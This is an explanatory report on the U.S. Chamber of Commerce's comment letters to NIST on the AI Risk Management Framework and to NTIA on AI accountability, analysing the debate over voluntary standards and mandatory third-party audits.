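# The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's comments on the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and the NTIA AI accountability inquiry

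## The two federal inquiries and the Chamber's letters

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce is the largest business lobby in the United States. Between September 2021 and June 2023, it wrote four letters to two federal agencies that were working out how companies should examine artificial intelligence (AI) systems and limit the harm those systems do. The first three went to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was drafting a voluntary guide to managing AI risk. The last went to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which had asked the public about audits and other ways of holding AI companies accountable. The Chamber supported NIST's guide as a voluntary one, had strong misgivings about compulsory outside audits, and suggested ways to divide responsibility between the companies that build AI and those that use it.

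The U.S. Chamber of Commerce is a private association whose members include companies of all sizes, trade associations, and state and local chambers of commerce. Despite its similar name, it is not part of the U.S. Department of Commerce, the federal cabinet department that includes NIST and NTIA. The Chamber has no government authority, and its letters have the same formal standing as comments from any other member of the public.

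The Chamber Technology Engagement Center (C_TEC), the Chamber's technology policy arm, wrote all four letters, and its policy director, Michael Richards, signed them. He wrote on behalf of business in general and did not name the member companies behind particular requests.

### NIST's AI Risk Management Framework

Congress ordered the guide NIST was drafting, the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021. The act directed NIST to develop "a voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy [AI] systems", according to the law firm Wiley's *NIST Seeks Feedback on Draft AI Risk Management Framework*. The word "voluntary" was therefore already in the statute when the Chamber sent its first letter.

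NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. It divides the work of managing risk into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

- Govern: the company writes its policies, decides who answers for the software, trains those people, and keeps an inventory of the AI systems it runs. This function runs through the other three.
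- Map: staff record what the software is for, whom it affects, which laws apply and what could go wrong. They should then know enough for a first decision on whether to go ahead at all.
- Measure: they choose metrics and test the software, before it goes into use and regularly afterwards. NIST wants people who did not build the system, either inside or outside the company, to take part. It also wants a record of the risks that nobody can measure.
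- Manage: the company ranks the risks and decides whether to reduce, transfer, avoid or accept each one. It monitors the software in use and keeps the means to switch it off.

These functions are divided into 19 categories and 72 subcategories, and a company may adopt some or all of them. NIST also lets each organization set its own risk tolerance, meaning how much risk it will accept, where no law or established guideline applies. A company could therefore carry out all four functions carefully and still deploy a tool that job applicants would consider too risky. When version 1.0 came out, it was not yet known whether the framework made AI systems more trustworthy, and NIST left measuring its effectiveness to future work.

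The playbook and profiles make the framework more specific. The playbook is an online companion, also voluntary, in which NIST suggests actions for reaching each outcome. A profile applies the framework to a particular setting, such as NIST's examples of hiring and fair housing. An organization can also write one profile of how it manages AI risk now and another of how it would like to, then plan how to close the gap. NIST does not prescribe a template for profiles.

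NIST opened the process with a request for information in July 2021 and later extended the deadline to 15 September (NIST, 2021). NIST's *AI RMF Development* (2021) lists a workshop in October and a concept paper in December. NIST released the first full draft on 17 March 2022. According to the law firm Covington's summary, the draft divided the characteristics of a trustworthy system into three classes: technical ones that designers control directly, socio-technical ones that need human judgment to assess, and guiding principles drawn from broader social norms. The draft had no profiles yet, and a promised guide to practice was not yet available.

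NIST issued a second draft on 18 August 2022 and released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023. By then it had replaced the three classes with a list of seven characteristics. According to that list, a trustworthy system does its intended job dependably, does not endanger people, withstands attacks and failures, protects privacy, and treats people fairly, which includes keeping harmful bias in check. Outsiders can learn how it was made and who answers for it, and users can understand how it reaches its results and what they mean. The first complete version of the playbook came out on 30 March 2023. The security vendor NordLayer reports that NIST published a profile for generative AI in July 2024 and is now revising version 1.0, with a version 1.1 to follow.

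### NTIA's inquiry into accountability

NTIA, which advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, published its request for comment on 13 April 2023 in the Federal Register (2023), the government's daily journal of official notices. NIST had been writing guidance for organizations to apply to themselves, while NTIA asked what would give people outside a company reliable evidence that its AI systems are legal, effective, safe and otherwise trustworthy. NTIA was open to both voluntary and mandatory measures. Some governments had already imposed requirements, including New York City, which had passed a law requiring bias audits of certain automated hiring tools.

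Much of the later argument depends on three words that people in the field use loosely, as NTIA acknowledged. An assessment is an examination of an AI system's risks or performance, often by the organization that builds or uses the system. An audit is an examination against stated criteria. NTIA's request allowed for both internal and external audits, but in its later report the agency used the word only for independent evaluations. A third-party audit is an audit by an independent outside body. A certification is a statement that a system has met set criteria.

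Suppose the job-screening software passes 30 percent of male applicants and 21 percent of female applicants. If the developer's own staff compare these rates to look for problems, they have made an assessment. If an independent firm checks the rates against a published criterion, that is a third-party audit. One such criterion is the four-fifths rule from employment law, which treats a selection rate below 80 percent of the highest group's rate as a warning sign of discrimination. The software falls short because the rate for women is only 70 percent of the rate for men. If it had met the criterion, the firm could have issued a certification saying so.

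The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) told NTIA that certification might suit higher-risk uses. It proposed a loose form of certification, in which the developer would release a statement explaining the standards to which it holds itself. A buyer would learn from the statement which standards the developer aims to meet, but would still have to trust the developer that the software meets them.

NTIA asked 34 questions, including what audits cost and who should pay for them, whether trade secrets hinder outside examiners, whether high-risk systems should come with certifications, and whether rules should cover single industries or the whole economy. It published its findings on 27 March 2024 in *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report*, whose principal author was Ellen Goodman. NTIA received more than 1,440 comments (Goodman, 2024), and an NTIA employee read every one. Individuals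 writing for themselves sent about 1,250, and about 175 came from organizations or people writing in an institutional role. Of those 175, about 48 percent came from industry, including trade associations, about 37 percent from advocacy groups, and about 15 percent from research organizations.

That is roughly 84 industry comments, including the Chamber's. Industry was the largest bloc among the organizations but a small minority of all commenters. Neither figure is a good measure of how much support a view had, since a single letter from a trade association may represent thousands of firms or only a handful of active ones.

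The online summary of NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Report* (2024) describes accountability as a chain in which each link depends on the others. Documentation, disclosures, and access to the system provide the information needed for independent evaluation, which includes audits and red-teaming (a structured search for a system's flaws, often by people acting as attackers). Evaluation can then lead to consequences, which may come from regulators, courts, or customers. Goodman gives the example of a rule requiring developers of high-risk systems to disclose their training data and the limits of their models' performance. Disclosure alone would not make a developer accountable, because someone must also be able to act on what it reveals.

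NTIA made eight recommendations to the federal government and grouped them under three headings.

- Guidance: agencies should work with interested parties on guidelines for audits and auditors, on standard disclosures, and on how existing liability rules apply to AI.
- Support: they should invest in the people and tools that independent evaluation needs, and in research on testing.
- Regulatory requirements: they should require independent evaluations of high-risk systems as needed, build up the government's capacity to deal with risks that cut across industries, and make federal contractors and grantees adopt sound practices for the AI they use in that work.

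The report created no legal duties, but in it NTIA favored mandatory evaluation or certification for some high-risk systems. This went well beyond the voluntary approach Congress had set for NIST.

### The four letters

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2021) first wrote to NIST before any draft of the AI Risk Management Framework existed. In April 2022 it responded to NIST's eight questions about the first draft (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2022). That September it commented on the second draft and the draft playbook (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2022). It wrote to NTIA nine months later.

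| Date of letter | Agency | Document under discussion |
|---|---|---|
| 15 September 2021 | NIST | Request for information of July 2021 |
| 29 April 2022 | NIST | First draft of the AI RMF, 17 March 2022 |
| 29 September 2022 | NIST | Second draft of the AI RMF, 18 August 2022, and draft playbook |
| 12 June 2023 | NTIA | Request for comment on AI accountability, 13 April 2023 |

C_TEC has continued to write to NIST. In September 2025, it commented on the agency's outline for a standard on AI testing and again supported voluntary standards (Richards, 2025).

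The letter to NTIA opens with a complaint about the exercise itself. The Chamber was concerned about the "enormous scope" of the questions and about the number of agencies asking for comments on AI at the same time. It thought that this made it hard for businesses to get important information across, and that poor coordination could end in a patchwork of guidelines. It then answered 27 of the 34 questions. The seven it left out, as they stand in the Federal Register, concerned the following subjects:

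- Question 10: the best definitions of terms such as "fair", "safe" and "trustworthy", and where their meaning has to vary by industry or jurisdiction.
- Question 13: what AI accountability could borrow from the checks that companies undergo on human rights and on environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters.
- Question 14: which existing laws that require an AI audit or assessment are most useful, and which least.
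- Question 24: the main barriers to accountability in the private sector, including barriers to independent audits.
- Question 29: how the shortage of measurable standards affects the uptake of audits and assessments.
- Question 32: what incentives government should explore.
- Question 33: how government can work with companies to encourage the best documentation practices.

NTIA had told commenters that they need not answer every question, so these gaps do not show the Chamber's motives. The Chamber also addressed some of the skipped subjects elsewhere in its letter. Under question 1, it said that auditing still needed more research and standardization, which bears on question 29. Under question 16, it proposed a legal protection for companies that test their own systems for bias and act on the results, which is the kind of incentive question 32 covered. The letter does not mention ESG checks.

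### The Chamber's earlier positions on AI

The Chamber had settled much of its outlook before either inquiry began, in a set of AI principles it published in 2019. Each of its four letters cites those principles or borrows their wording. The first principle, as the Chamber quoted it to NTIA, is that "Trustworthy AI is a [p]artnership". The Chamber meant that AI changes too fast and is too complex for governments alone to make it trustworthy, so they must work with companies, universities and civil society. Other principles that it quoted to NIST urge governments to be mindful of existing rules and to avoid "a patchwork of AI policies at the subnational level", meaning rules that differ between states or cities.

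A second source was the Chamber's AI Commission, formally the Commission on Competitiveness, Inclusion, and Innovation, co-chaired by former members of Congress John Delaney and Mike Ferguson. The Chamber submitted comments to it through C_TEC in April 2022 (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2022). Because the Chamber created the commission, the commission's agreement with the Chamber is weaker evidence than agreement from an independent panel would be.

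The commission's report came out on 9 March 2023, five weeks before NTIA's request, and called for risk-based regulation that fills gaps in existing law. Under risk-based regulation, rules are stricter for uses of AI that could do more harm, so software for approving loans would face more scrutiny than software for sorting invoices. Filling gaps means adding new laws only where existing ones, such as those on discrimination and consumer protection, don't cover a harm.

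The commission also wanted a precise legal definition of AI, flexible enough to keep up with the technology but narrow enough to exclude ordinary software. The definition would determine which products any new rule covered. The Chamber was therefore open to some regulation of AI when it wrote to NTIA three months later. It told the agency that rules should focus on the most harmful uses, and that the wider governance framework should come from a voluntary process that included business.

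## Voluntary standards and the changes the Chamber sought from NIST

In its first letter to NIST, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2021) asked for a voluntary framework flexible enough for many industries and companies of every size. Congress had already decided that the framework would be voluntary, but NIST could still decide how specific to make it, which risks to cover, and whether to define how much risk was acceptable.

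### The case for a voluntary framework

The Chamber argued that AI has too many uses for one set of detailed rules. Many companies use it to improve internal processes, where mistakes are unlikely to hurt anyone, while others use it in health care, hiring or policing. The Chamber proposed a "risk triage", in which an organization classifies a use as low-risk or high-risk before choosing safeguards. It noted that Canada and the European Commission were sorting uses in a similar way. But the Commission was doing so in a proposed binding law. The variety of uses is a good reason not to treat them all alike, but a weaker reason to oppose compulsory rules for the riskiest ones.

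The Chamber made a stronger argument when it warned NIST not to set requirements for "explainability", "auditability" and similar qualities while researchers were still working out what they should mean in practice. Such requirements could also conflict with privacy and security. A company that had to explain its hiring software by disclosing details of the training data and the algorithm might expose personal information and make the model easier for attackers to copy. NIST can revise voluntary guidance as methods improve, whereas a legislature may take years to amend a statute. The argument is weaker for risks that companies already know how to test for, such as unequal selection rates.

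A company also tends to know more than a regulator about its own data, customers and past failures. The Chamber wanted companies to fit AI into their existing risk management. As an example from banking, it referred NIST to SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's guidance on managing the risks of financial models. But banks developed these practices under close government supervision, so those practices are a poor guide to what companies do without it. NIST also observed that developers often do not know how their systems will be used, so perhaps no single company sees the whole risk.

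Even without compulsory standards, companies can face serious consequences for their mistakes. An employer whose software discriminates may be sued and get bad publicity, and the developer may lose customers. The Chamber made a related point when it told NIST that trust is central to AI businesses. These pressures work best when people can see a harm and trace it to its source, but a rejected job applicant may never learn that software played a part.

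The Chamber also objected to the word "avoiding" in NIST's request for information, which listed it as one way to respond to risk. The Chamber said avoiding risk was infeasible for any technology, since an AI system can make mistakes even when its data contain no errors, and asked NIST to focus on mitigation. But in risk management, avoiding a risk usually means not doing the thing that creates it. For example, an employer can avoid the risk of biased hiring software by not buying any. NIST kept avoidance as an option in version 1.0, but it agreed with the Chamber's underlying point and warned that trying to eliminate all risk can waste resources.

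Finally, the Chamber wanted NIST to acknowledge that nobody can yet measure some AI risks, and that this should not hold back innovation. NIST accepted the first point but not the second. In its view, a company's inability to measure a risk does not show whether the risk is high or low, and the company should consider other ways of tracking it.

### What the Chamber asked NIST to change

The Chamber's requests became more specific once NIST had published drafts. In April it commented mostly on the first draft's terms and functions (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2022), and in September it focused more on who would use the framework and how (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2022).

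| Request | Letter | Draft under discussion | AI RMF 1.0 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let organizations set their own risk tolerance | April, September | Let them define their own risk thresholds | Keeps this, subject to existing law and guidelines | Already there |
| Replace "accuracy" with "predictive accuracy" | April | Listed accuracy as a technical characteristic | Keeps the term, but not in the Measure subcategories | Partly adopted |
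| Compare AI with the human process it replaces | September | Left this out, according to the Chamber | Calls for a baseline, but warns that it is hard to construct | Partly adopted |
| Add a decommissioning stage | April | Covered deactivation but lacked this stage, according to the Chamber | Includes procedures for retiring systems, though not as a lifecycle stage | Adopted in substance |
| Avoid policy judgments | April | Contained some, according to the Chamber | Favors no legal regime, but still covers fairness and environmental impact | Neutrality on law already there; the rest not adopted |
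| Write guidance for executives | September | Named senior managers among its main readers | Makes executives responsible for risk decisions, without a separate guide | Not adopted |
| Help small firms phase the framework in | September | First draft had already acknowledged their difficulties | Acknowledges them again, without a phased plan | Not adopted |
| Give large language models their own risk profiles | September | NIST asked which applications might need future updates | Names them as a possible subject for a profile | Partly adopted; a profile followed in 2024 |

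On risk tolerance, the Chamber endorsed what NIST had already written. FedScoop's *NIST releases expanded artificial intelligence risk management framework draft* reports that NIST simplified its explanation of risk thresholds in the second draft. NIST kept the principle in version 1.0.

In its request about accuracy, the Chamber wanted developers to choose a measure that suited the model and be able to defend it. This addressed a real problem. If only 5 of every 100 applicants are suited to a job, software that rejects everyone is right 95 percent of the time but useless. The first draft of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* had listed accuracy as a technical characteristic, next to reliability, robustness and resilience. Adding the word "predictive" would not have helped much, since the useless software also has a predictive accuracy of 95 percent. NIST eventually gave more useful advice,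 telling organizations to consider false positives and false negatives, use test data that resemble real conditions, and regularly check whether their metrics are appropriate.

The "human-baseline approach" matters more because it could change which systems a company considers safe enough to use. The Chamber wanted NIST to judge AI against the human systems it replaces, not against "vague AI-related risks". The hiring software that passes 30 percent of men and 21 percent of women passes women at 70 percent of the men's rate. If the employer's recruiters used to pass 30 percent of men and 18 percent of women, they passed women at only 60 percent of the men's rate. Rejecting the software because it fell short of 80 percent would then keep a process that treated women worse.

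This is a strong argument for comparing AI with people, but the comparison doesn't show whether the result is acceptable. The software still falls short of the four-fifths rule, even though it is better than the recruiters. Popular software could also reject the same people at hundreds of employers, while a biased recruiter affects the applicants to one. NIST similarly warned that AI can increase the speed and scale of bias. It also noted that AI and people do different tasks, and do them differently, which makes a fair baseline hard to construct. Elsewhere in version 1.0, it advised companies to consider workable alternatives that do not use AI, which may lead a company to conclude that the human process is better.

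The Chamber asked NIST to avoid policy judgments because it was concerned that the framework would be hard to adopt while laws were still developing. It wanted organizations to be able to add whatever standards lawmakers and standards bodies later produced. NIST could only partly comply, because any list of what makes AI trustworthy includes some values and leaves out others, and NIST's list included fairness and privacy. But NIST did not prescribe how to weigh these values against each other. A company choosing between a more accurate model and one that people can understand must decide for itself, and NIST asks only that it do so openly and be able to justify the result.

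The Chamber's other requests were more practical. It wanted different editions of the playbook for different readers, including one for lawyers and executives, because it thought the draft was aimed at technologists. Along with its request about decommissioning, it asked for contingency plans so that services would not stop when a company switched off a faulty system. NIST's advice in version 1.0 covers both replacing and deactivating such systems. The Chamber also asked NIST to replace the word "auditing" with "assessment", a change tied to the dispute over outside audits.

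### Whether the Chamber caused the changes

Some passages in version 1.0 closely match the Chamber's letters. In September 2022 the Chamber asked NIST to encourage developers to test different transparency tools together with deployers, and version 1.0 contains almost the same sentence. These tools include model cards, which are short documents describing a model's purpose, performance and limits. Version 1.0 also closely follows the Chamber's wording on considering the burden transparency places on the organization that provides it, but omits the reference to innovation and competitiveness and adds the need to protect proprietary information.

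Shared wording is better evidence of influence than a shared idea, but it does not show that the Chamber caused the change. NIST may have taken the sentences from another commenter, or the Chamber may have repeated language already in circulation. Trade associations often have members in common and may send an agency similar text. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), which represents technology companies, also commented at each stage. ITI (2022) sent its response to the first draft on the same day as the Chamber, and later told NIST that it was happy to see some of its earlier feedback in the second draft.

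Organizations outside the business lobby made some of the same requests. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the federal government, asked NIST for examples of the difficulties that small and medium-sized organizations would face. NIST could also have made some changes without prompting from commenters. Large language models became far more prominent after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, two months after the Chamber's letter, and in October 2023 the president ordered NIST to write guidance on generative AI. NIST would probably have written its 2024 profile without the Chamber's request. Better evidence of the Chamber's influence would be an explanation from NIST of why it made a change, or a phrase NIST adopted that appeared in the Chamber's letter but in no earlier draft or other comment.

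### The case against relying on voluntary standards

In its 2024 accountability report, NTIA pointed to a weakness in standards that do not prescribe outcomes. They set no threshold for acceptable risk, so a company can follow them without showing that its risks are acceptable. Suppose two employers use the same hiring software and both follow NIST's framework. One requires the women's selection rate to be at least 80 percent of the men's, while the other accepts 60 percent. Both can document their decisions and monitor the results. An applicant who knows only that an employer uses the framework cannot tell which threshold it chose.

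The Chamber's best reply is that acceptable risk depends on the setting, so NIST could not have chosen one threshold for both hiring software and medical devices. That is a good reason to keep thresholds out of a general framework, but it does not explain why regulators should not set them for particular uses, as employment agencies did with the four-fifths rule. NIST acknowledged that its framework may not yet be readily applicable where people have not resolved how to set risk tolerance.

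The people who set the tolerance also differ from the people who bear the risk. The employer saves money by screening applications with software, while applicants bear much of the harm when the software wrongly rejects them. NIST asks companies to document the risks that remain for buyers and users after the companies have taken precautions. This documentation helps those who see it, but applicants may be neither buyers nor users.

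Critics of voluntary rules also argue that companies have too little incentive to follow them, especially when precautions are expensive and competitors skip them. The Chamber conceded part of this in 2021, when NIST asked about the greatest challenges in managing AI risk. It said that limited resources and existing incentives made it difficult to invest in the work. NIST also wrote in version 1.0 that using the framework would not by itself provide the right incentives. Lawsuits, lost customers, and state laws that reward companies for using the framework may provide some of them. These incentives come from outside the framework, so the voluntary approach depends on how well the surrounding law works.

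The weakness is greatest for collective harms, which fall on a group or on society as a whole. In question 4, NTIA asked whether accountability measures could address such harms, including damage to the democratic process. Under question 17, on matching accountability to risk, the Chamber wanted to limit risk to "specific harm to individuals". This narrow definition is practical because companies can investigate a particular person's complaint more easily than a claim that AI has damaged public debate, and because it keeps regulators from acting on speculation.

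But the definition fits poorly even with unlawful discrimination, the Chamber's own example of a concrete harm in 2021. To tell whether hiring software favors men, someone has to compare its results for many men and women, so a strict focus on individual cases could miss the harm. NIST's definition of harm in version 1.0 is broader and includes harm to communities, society and the environment. In its comments on the first draft, the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization, asked NIST to put more emphasis on unlikely but very damaging events, especially catastrophic risks to society. A company that looked only for specific harm to individuals would have little reason to plan for such events.

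### Use and revision of the framework since 2023

It is difficult to tell how widely companies use the framework, because they do not have to report their use to NIST. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* web page, the agency collects examples of how organizations use and build on it. These show that some organizations find the framework useful, but not what share of companies use it. A company can also say it uses the framework whether it follows two of the 72 subcategories or all of them. Even a reliable count of users would not show whether their systems had become safer.

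NIST has added to the framework since 2023. It released a generative AI profile in July 2024 and a concept note in April 2026 for a profile on critical infrastructure, such as power and water services. These profiles are voluntary and provide some of the specific guidance that the Chamber had requested for particular uses.

In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the framework, according to a notice that now accompanies NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023). One likely target is a category under the Govern function that prioritizes workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. It is less clear what will happen to the subcategory on the environmental impact of AI models. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) still listed the revised framework as future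 work.

In 2021 the Chamber had urged NIST to seek public comment before deciding whether the framework needed an update, and in 2022 it had asked the agency to stay away from policy judgments. The White House decided on these changes before NIST had revised anything, and they are plainly policy judgments. They also show a risk in the voluntary approach that the Chamber did not emphasize, which is that a new administration can quickly redirect guidance that an agency can quickly update as technology improves. Companies that built their procedures around version 1.0 may then have to decide whether to follow the changes.

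Dickey's *AI by any other name?* reports that on 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". NIST's main page on AI is now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), but it still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its original name.

### The October 2025 letter on documentation

The Chamber has continued to ask for flexibility as NIST moves from general guidance to more detailed standards. Richards (2025) wrote to NIST in October about its outline for a standard on documenting AI models and datasets. The outline was part of NIST's "zero drafts" project, in which NIST writes early versions of standards for standards bodies to develop. The Chamber liked NIST's template for documenting models, which it thought gave relevant information without making the format too rigid. It also supported exceptions for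 security, privacy and proprietary information, but it wanted less prescriptive language overall.

The Chamber asked NIST to leave out of the standard the types of algorithms used, the model's size in parameters (the numerical values a model learns in training) and its hyperparameters (the settings developers choose for training). It considered these details sensitive and their place in the standard ambiguous. It also warned that detailed records of training data could breach licenses and contracts, expose personal information and lead to more lawsuits. These concerns matter even for a voluntary standard, because customers can write it into contracts and lawmakers can refer to it in statutes.

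The Chamber wanted NIST to prioritize transparency about models over transparency about datasets, which is in some tension with its wish to omit the three details, since all of them are facts about models. How much their omission would matter depends on the reader. An employer choosing hiring software would learn more from test results for men and women than from the number of parameters, but a researcher trying to explain why those results differed would want to know the type of algorithm.

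## Whether outside audits should be required

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's objection to outside audits began as a request about wording. In a letter dated 29 April 2022 and published on 4 May, the Chamber noted that NIST's first draft mentioned "auditors" and "auditing". It asked NIST to state that companies may audit their own AI systems and that "auditing" does not necessarily mean an external audit. It also asked NIST to point out that audits vary in quality because technical standards for them were still in development.

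Five months later the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked NIST to drop the word "auditing" from a question in its draft playbook, which companies were to consider "when auditing an AI system". The Chamber thought "assessment" more appropriate because auditing lacked robust standards. A company can carry out an assessment with its own staff, whereas a customer or lawmaker might take "auditing" to require an outsider.

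By June 2023 NTIA was asking about compulsory measures as well as voluntary ones. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) told the agency there were "strong apprehensions" about any mandatory third-party audit requirement. It did not object to audits that companies choose to buy.

The Chamber did not object to examining AI systems. It told NTIA that assessments reduce the risk of harm because they find problems that a company can correct before deployment. It wanted companies to build checks into every stage of a system's life, at intervals suited to each industry. It also accepted developer-issued certification for higher-risk uses.

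The Chamber was more guarded about what outsiders could see. For generative AI, it listed records that a company might need to keep, including data sources, model changes and outputs. But it wanted these records for internal review and expected companies to treat much of the information as proprietary. It also warned that keeping them could expose companies to data protection claims and conflict with privacy laws that require deletion. It left industry and outside researchers to work out together what companies should disclose, and an outside auditor could do little until they had done so.

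### The Chamber's argument against a requirement

The Chamber's first premise was that the standards auditors would need were immature. The four-fifths rule gives auditors of hiring software a numerical threshold, but no comparable rule determines whether a chatbot is safe enough or explains itself well enough. Good tests also take a long time to build. According to Anthropic's *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023), which the AI developer sent to NTIA, one test of social bias in language models took seven PhD students and a professor six months, or about 2.5 person-years of work.

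The second premise was that there were too few auditors. Few people disputed this in 2023. Goodman, writing for NTIA, reported that commenters considered the workforce for evaluating AI systems inadequate. If a law suddenly required thousands of audits, companies might wait months for a competent auditor or hire an incompetent one.

The third premise was that audits are expensive. The Chamber told NTIA that audits and assessments can cost "hundreds of thousands of dollars" and that developers would pass the cost of audits on to their clients. Firms that could not afford the expense might merge with others or stay out of the market, leaving fewer competitors and perhaps less innovation.

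An audit at a given price would burden a small developer more than a large one. If an audit cost $300,000, it would take 15 percent of the annual budget of a developer that spends $2 million a year, but only 0.03 percent of the budget of one that spends $1 billion. Passing the cost on to clients would not remove the difference. A developer with 1,000 clients could recover it by charging each $300, while one with 10 clients would have to charge each $30,000 and would probably lose some of them.

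This is a good argument against requiring the same audit of everyone. It is less persuasive against requiring audits only for high-risk systems, or audits that vary in depth with the size of the developer and the possible harm. The Chamber gave no source for its figure and did not say what kind of system or audit it applied to. The figure also covered assessments, which the Chamber supported. Cost is a reason to prefer internal assessments only if they cost less than outside audits, and the Chamber did not give separate figures to show that they do.

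The Chamber's answer on financial regulation is hard to reconcile with the rest of its case. It praised the "proactive regulatory supervision and examination" of financial institutions, which it said can remedy risks before they harm consumers. Those examiners are outsiders, and banks cannot refuse their examinations. The Chamber could reply that bank examiners are public officials who apply long-established rules, and that AI auditors had no such rules. That would be a reason to delay an audit requirement, and perhaps to give the work to regulators, but not to rule out a requirement permanently.

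### The case for a requirement

Much of the dispute is about what an audit is for. The Chamber told NTIA that audits, certifications and assessments help organizations make their algorithms easier to explain. For that purpose, a company's own staff may be the best auditors, since they have the data and know the system. But NTIA was asking about evidence for outsiders, and a rejected job applicant has little reason to trust an employer's own finding that its software is fair.

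NTIA warned that companies may evaluate themselves more leniently than outsiders would. It quoted the engineering association IEEE, which called letting developers certify their own software "a clear conflict of interest". This objection applies directly to the certification that the Chamber proposed. Leniency need not involve dishonesty, since staff who have spent two years on a product may not think of the test that it would fail.

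One argument for requiring audits is that the shortage of auditors may last until someone does. People do not train for a profession that has no customers, and companies have little reason to pay for an audit that might embarrass them. Protofect, one of NTIA's commenters, saw few incentives for external audits unless the law, clients or partners demanded them. NTIA agreed that requirements would help the field mature faster.

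Clients sometimes demand outside audits. BSA, a trade association for business software companies, observed in *Comments on the National Information and Telecommunications Administration AI Accountability Policy* that customers often require vendors to hold outside cybersecurity certifications. An employer could likewise refuse to buy unaudited hiring software, but its demand for audits is likely to be weaker because it would be paying mostly to protect applicants, while buyers of security software are protecting themselves.

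Several advocacy groups wanted government to act. EPIC (2023), a privacy organization, urged robust federal policies on algorithmic audits and impact assessments. In its *NTIA Request for Comment* (2023), the Center for AI and Digital Policy called for mandatory assessments, audits and certifications throughout a system's life. Elsewhere, however, EPIC and two other groups warned against regulation that relies primarily on auditing, especially by companies themselves or contractors they hire. Like the Chamber, they were concerned about small firms, and they thought that in practice this approach overburdens them and strengthens the largest companies.

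Requiring audits would not by itself make auditors independent. A developer that chooses and pays its auditor may not rehire one who finds too many faults. NTIA considered borrowing independence rules from financial auditing, but recognized that strict rules would shrink an already small supply of auditors and could raise prices. Looser rules would let more auditors qualify, but their audits would be less reliable.

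### NTIA's use of the Chamber's letter

NTIA's 2024 report cites the Chamber in at least seven notes. Three are about audits, and they show which parts of the Chamber's argument the agency took up. Of the other four, two are about a federal privacy law, one is about science education and one is about government data.

- Note 51 lists the Chamber among commenters who thought voluntary commitments to audits or other independent evaluations would suffice. This is a reasonable reading of the whole letter, but on the page NTIA cites the Chamber discusses costs and asks government to support voluntary resources. It does not say that voluntary outside evaluation would be enough.
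- Note 230 cites the Chamber on the readiness of internal assessments and the immaturity of external standards. NTIA agreed that internal evaluations were more mature.
- Note 246 cites the Chamber's cost estimate as an argument against required evaluations. NTIA then cites two commenters on the other side. The Certification Working Group called the costs modest compared with overall development costs, and Protofect said that they vary widely and that tiers of auditing could reduce them.

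NTIA concluded that the costs of mandatory audits "can be managed", and collected four suggestions for doing so. A central board could develop audit standards so that nobody pays for the same work twice. Auditors could ask specific questions of a system without obtaining all the data behind it, which would also help protect trade secrets. Auditors could also build on assessments that companies already perform. Trade associations or government could help firms comply. These proposals are sensible, but NTIA did not estimate how much they would save, so it did not show that a small developer could afford an audit.

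NTIA accepted much of what the Chamber said about the state of the field but drew a different conclusion. It recommended requiring evaluations and regulatory inspections of high-risk systems, though it conceded that requiring audits of all such systems might not yet be feasible and that some requirements might have to wait. In the meantime, it wanted the government to help create audit methods and auditor certifications, and to build its own capacity to evaluate systems in case private auditors fell short.

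NTIA also said that an auditor should at least be able to check a developer's claims about whether a system suits its purpose, how it performs and how the company controls it. It wanted auditors to apply substantive criteria that don't depend on those claims as well. Without such criteria, a developer could pass by claiming very little, which is also a weakness of the Chamber's version of certification.

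### Disagreement within industry

Business groups mostly agreed that mandatory outside audits were premature, but they differed on what government should require instead. Business Roundtable (2023), an association of more than 200 chief executives, took a position close to the Chamber's. According to NTIA's report, the group wanted government to encourage self-assessment and opposed uniform requirements for third-party assessments. It also argued that some features of responsible AI may not lend themselves to technical standards at all, because the systems change quickly and have so many uses. If so, those features would not become auditable as standards mature.

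TechNet (2023), a network of technology executives, called an audit mandate "premature" and noted that AI auditing had no established system of credentials like the one in financial services. It also said that some sophisticated developers' internal programs far surpassed anything outsiders offered, and that audits could expose trade secrets or threaten national security. TechNet may well have been right about internal programs in 2023, but that argument against a mandate is weakest for developers whose programs are poor.

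BSA went further than the Chamber. For high-risk uses, it wanted federal law to require both developers and deployers to conduct impact assessments, which are internal studies of a system's risks. Companies would certify that they had done the assessments, keep them confidential, and give them to regulators on request during an investigation. BSA argued that publication would make staff less candid. In a later post, BSA (2024) added that internal assessments protect proprietary information and cost less, which matters most to smaller companies.

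BSA's proposal would give regulators a record to examine when something went wrong, which a purely voluntary system might not. An applicant would still have only the company's word that an assessment was done. BSA supported its preference with a report on the advantages of impact assessments by a consultancy and Workday, a BSA member that sells human resources software. BSA's more original argument was that, without common standards, companies can choose the auditor with the most favorable criteria and scope. This problem affects voluntary audits as much as mandatory ones.

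PwC, an accounting firm, suggested to NTIA that companies should have to disclose any third-party assurance or say that no AI accountability work had been done. Disclosure would cost far less than an audit and let buyers judge for themselves. PwC had a commercial interest in the outcome because it sells assurance services, as did software companies, which would have to pay for any required audits.

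Two leading AI developers favored compulsory measures for the most capable models. Anthropic wanted government to mandate external red-teaming before developers release advanced systems, either through a central body such as NIST or by giving outside researchers access. But it wanted good options for external red-teaming in place first, because almost everyone able to do the work was inside private laboratories. It also warned that failing to find a dangerous behavior does not prove that the model lacks it. OpenAI thought voluntary commitments were enough for matters such as testing before deployment, according to NTIA's report, but supported licensing for future generations of the most capable models.

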